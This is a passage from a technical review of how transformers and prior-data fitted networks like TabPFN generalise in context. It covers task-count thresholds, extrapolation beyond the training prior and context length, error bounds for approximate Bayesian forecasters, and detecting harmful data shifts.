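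The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights per task, from about 16,000 tasks when each had 8 weights to about 65,000 when each had 32. Penalising large network weights lowered the threshold, but predictions also got worse. Adding layers or width to a small transformer raised the threshold.

### Training on part of the task space

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of training tasks and the range they were drawn from. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and training used only directions within an angle φ of a fixed one. They then tested the transformers on all directions, including those nearly opposite the fixed one.

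With noise-free data, transformers trained on angles below about 120° did well only on the kinds of task they had trained on, while those trained on larger angles did about equally well in every direction. With noisy data, the threshold was about 135°. The threshold did not depend on the depth of the network or the number of dimensions. A Bayesian learner with the training prior cannot do equally well in every direction, because the prior gives zero probability to directions not included in training. The best it could do is choose the closest direction the prior allows, and transformers trained on 45° or more did better than that.

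The result is less dramatic than "training on a subset" suggests, because the training tasks were drawn from most of the possible directions. Directions within 120° of a fixed one make up about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions and 75% in three. The transformers did extrapolate, since the hardest test tasks were at least 55° from any training task.

The transformers also extrapolated within a single family, linear functions. Goddard and colleagues list studies in which transformers failed when the distribution of inputs changed, when the type of function changed, or when test tasks were at right angles to all training tasks. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that transformers given unfamiliar functions behaved as if they were fitting the closest function from training. The extrapolation and the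 failures are compatible if networks learn a general procedure for a family of functions and apply it to any task in that family.

### Why the wide rule comes first

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the finite and wide rules in three settings, including regression and classification. When trained on an intermediate number of tasks, the transformers first resembled the wide rule and moved to the finite one as training continued. Aswadi and colleagues found the same order with 32 regression tasks, using the posterior they recovered from the transformer's simulated data. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this order as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The finite rule has a lower training loss, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. A model of this trade-off with three fitted parameters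 closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing without fitted parameters. Each of their D tasks is a topic, a probability distribution over K words, and training uses N documents of T words each. The wide rule gives a word that has appeared c times among t words the probability

(c + 1) / (t + K)

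With two words, this is the coin rule from earlier. A network has to learn about K² numbers to apply it, however many topics there are. The finite rule requires the topics themselves, which have D(K − 1) free parameters. For a learner that uses the data optimally, the average extra loss compared with the finite rule is approximately

D(K − 1) / (2NT)

With 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, this falls to 0.01 nats after 6,200 documents. Transformers converged to the finite rule at the predicted rate, and their loss on new topics fell and then rose.

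According to this theory, a sufficiently capable network with enough data always ends up using the finite rule. That is hard to reconcile with the threshold Raventós and colleagues found. At 32,768 tasks, their standard training run supplied about 62,000 examples per task, or nearly 8,000 for each unknown weight. If a similar count applies to regression, a shortage of data cannot fully explain why the transformers kept using the wide rule.

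Capacity is a plausible second reason. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), widening the network from 32 to 512 units moved the transition from about 32 tasks to about 390. Data per task also mattered in that experiment. Adding tasks normally left less data for each, but when the researchers kept the amount per task constant, the network retained the finite rule at every number of tasks they tried, up to 256. The number of tasks at which the transition occurs therefore depends partly on the training budget. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that it does not depend on the tasks used for testing.

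### Whether the departure is a failure or a gain

The transformers' departure from the training prior is amortisation error on the training tasks, since the network has a higher loss there than the best rule for those tasks, but it improves predictions on the wider family. Ridge regression is the exact Bayesian answer under a normal prior, so the behaviour that Raventós and colleagues call non-Bayesian is a departure from one particular prior rather than from Bayesian prediction in general.

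The right standard depends on the tasks the network will face. A biologist who will only ever identify five known species should prefer the finite rule. Narrow training also helps when data are scarce. In experiments by Goddard and colleagues, transformers trained on small angles beat least squares on short contexts from the kind of task they were trained on. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a proof by Azizian and Hasan that this trade-off is general. Choosing training tasks that make a network more robust to unfamiliar tasks also makes it need more data from each task.

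The departure is an unreliable safeguard because it can vanish with longer training or a larger network. A user with a simulator does not need it. If the simulator draws a new species from the normal prior in every round, the wide rule that the user wants also has the lowest training loss. The departure's reliability matters more for networks trained on a fixed collection of real data sets, where nobody can draw new tasks.

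### Contexts longer than in training

A context can also be unfamiliar because of its length. Kang and colleagues note that TabPFN's second version was trained on at most 2,048 rows but remains highly competitive with up to 10,000. Normalised attention may be one reason. In their attention-based solver for Gaussian processes, a step size that suits short contexts can cause divergence on longer ones if attention isn't normalised.

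The earlier example had one context point, a noise variance of 0.25 and a step size of 0.5, and each step multiplied the error by 0.375. With ten points at the same location, the factor becomes 1 − 0.5 × 10.25 = −4.1, so the error grows fourfold at each step. Normalised attention divides the weights by their sum, which is 10 here. The factor is then 1 − 0.5 × 1.025 = 0.49, so the calculation converges.

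Experiments supported this. Kang and colleagues trained transformers on 64 to 128 points and tested them on 40 to 200. When the number of points fell outside the training range, the error jumped in models without normalisation but stayed stable in models with it. Ordinary transformers already normalise their attention weights, but the solver also has to divide the noise term by the sum of the weights, and a standard attention layer does not pass that sum on. This is related to the weakness noted earlier, that averaging hides the number of observations.

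Long contexts remain difficult even with normalisation. With smooth functions, neighbouring points become nearly redundant as their number grows, and the solver converges more slowly. Kang and colleagues prove that a depth roughly proportional to the number of points is enough for a given accuracy, though they do not expect practical networks to follow this rule exactly. In tests with up to 1,024 points, deeper networks and networks trained on longer contexts did better. At a fixed depth, predictions moved further from the exact ones as the context grew.

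Nagler's analysis treats the trained network as a fixed formula applied to n rows, without assuming that it is Bayesian. It splits the network's error into variance, which comes from the particular rows observed, and bias, which would remain after averaging over many data sets. If replacing one row changes the forecast by at most a constant times n^(−α), the random part of the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(1/2−α), so it vanishes as n grows when α is greater than 1/2. The coin rule satisfies this with α = 1, since changing one toss's result changes its forecast by 1/(n + 2).

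Bias vanishes only if the forecast depends increasingly on rows close to the new input. Suppose insects are longer in warm places, and a network averages all measured lengths. More rows make its forecast steadier, but the forecast converges to the overall average, which is too low for warm sites and too high for cold ones. Nagler finds that the transformer design used in the first TabPFN ensures that variance falls but does not ensure that the forecast relies more on nearby rows, and that a simple correction after training reduces TabPFN's bias. Predictions can therefore improve on longer contexts only because variance falls, without the network approaching the exact prediction.

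### Which guarantees survive approximation

An exact Bayesian forecaster has a guarantee for every task in its prior, including rare ones. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask what remains of it when a network is only close to exact. They add up the squared errors in the forecast probabilities over a whole sequence. For a task with prior probability w, the exact forecaster's expected total is at most log(1/w), using the natural logarithm. For a network whose average log loss over whole sequences is at most η bits above the minimum, they prove a bound of

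1.10 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term grows slowly as tasks become rarer, but the second grows in inverse proportion to w. The table uses η = 0.1 bits.

| Prior probability of the task | Bound for the exact forecaster | Bound for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 1,100 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 110,000 |

The η/w term is unavoidable in the worst case. If a task always begins with a sequence that has a one-in-a-million probability under the prior, a network could replace its next 100,000 forecasts after that beginning with 50/50 guesses, and its average loss would rise by at most 0.1 bits. On this task, all 100,000 forecasts would be useless. Li and Teng also study Solomonoff's prior, which covers every process a computer can simulate. Each extra bit in a process's shortest program roughly halves its probability under this prior, and so roughly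 doubles the penalty.

Averaged over the prior, the excess squared error is only of order η. If no task is more than C times as common in use as in training, the error bound is of order log C + Cη. Because the bound grows with C, developers have a reason to simulate more of the rare tasks they care about. In the table, raising a task's share from one in a million to one in 10,000 lowers the network's bound a hundredfold. For tasks the prior excludes, w is zero and the bound is infinite.

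A real network's errors may fall where they do less harm than in this construction. But Hülskamp and colleagues found the largest errors at context sizes that were rare in training, so the worst case has some empirical support.

### Detecting a harmful shift

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common case in which a network may fail on a user's data, where the new rows differ from the labelled rows in the context. The simulators draw both from the same process, so the networks are not trained to handle such differences.

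The method, CALD, needs some labelled rows of the usual kind, called anchors, and a batch of new, unlabelled rows. It briefly retrains the final part of the network to predict the anchors correctly and to contradict the network's earlier predictions on the new batch. If the new rows resemble the anchors, these aims conflict and the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows are very different, the network can change its predictions on them without affecting the anchors, and the anchor loss falls further. CALD repeats this on K ordinary batches to measure the usual range of anchor loss, and raises an alarm when the loss for a new batch is unusually low.

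If the alarm threshold is set at the lowest fraction α of the ordinary results, the probability of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), which is 6% for α = 0.05 and K = 99. In tests with TabPFN and TabICL on 14 data sets, CALD matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones.

The theory behind detection is weaker. The proof that the anchor loss falls covers only extreme shifts. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the proof's condition on ten data sets and it failed on all of them, although the conflict between the two aims behaved as expected on nine. The false-alarm guarantee also requires settings chosen in advance, but the learning rates in the main comparison were chosen using data with known shifts. CALD compares new rows with the user's labelled rows, so there is no difference to detect if the whole table is unlike anything in the prior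 but consistent within itself. Disagreement between separately trained networks may help in that case, since Hülskamp and colleagues found more disagreement on data sets outside the prior.

Training on shifting data has not solved the problem so far. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version of TabPFN trained on processes that change over time. Every harmful shift remained harmful, and on three data sets the predictions became measurably worse.

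### What scores on real tables show

Networks trained on simulated tables do well on real ones. Nguyen and colleagues say that TabPFN and TabICL have overtaken gradient-boosted trees, long the standard method for tables. TabFM ranked highest on a public benchmark. Another benchmark, TabArena, uses Elo ratings, which are based on how often a method beats its rivals. On its classification tables, TabICLv2 has a rating of 1575, and the ensemble of eight full-size networks that Hülskamp and colleagues trained reached 1552, a difference within the margin of error.

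Such scores combine all five terms of the deployment error, so they do not show how closely a network matches its posterior predictive distribution. A network with a worse match can score higher. Suppose again that species average 15 cm instead of 10 cm, and that two networks make forecasts after three measurements. One reproduces the exact forecast under the training prior. The other does not use the prior and centres its forecast on the sample mean, with a variance of 5.33.

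| Network | Amortisation error (nats) | Extra loss on the real species (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact under the training prior | 0 | 0.168 |
| Ignores the prior | 0.016 | 0.144 |

The second network predicts better on real species because its error happens to offset the error in the prior. A benchmark would rank it first and would not show that it had failed to learn the forecast it was trained to make.

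A direct check needs a reference forecast, which is rarely available for real data. In one small example, Kang and colleagues compared a prior-data fitted network with a Gaussian process fitted to the same Sacramento house prices. The two models gave similar means and 5% and 95% quantiles across most of the map, but differed in areas with no sales nearby.
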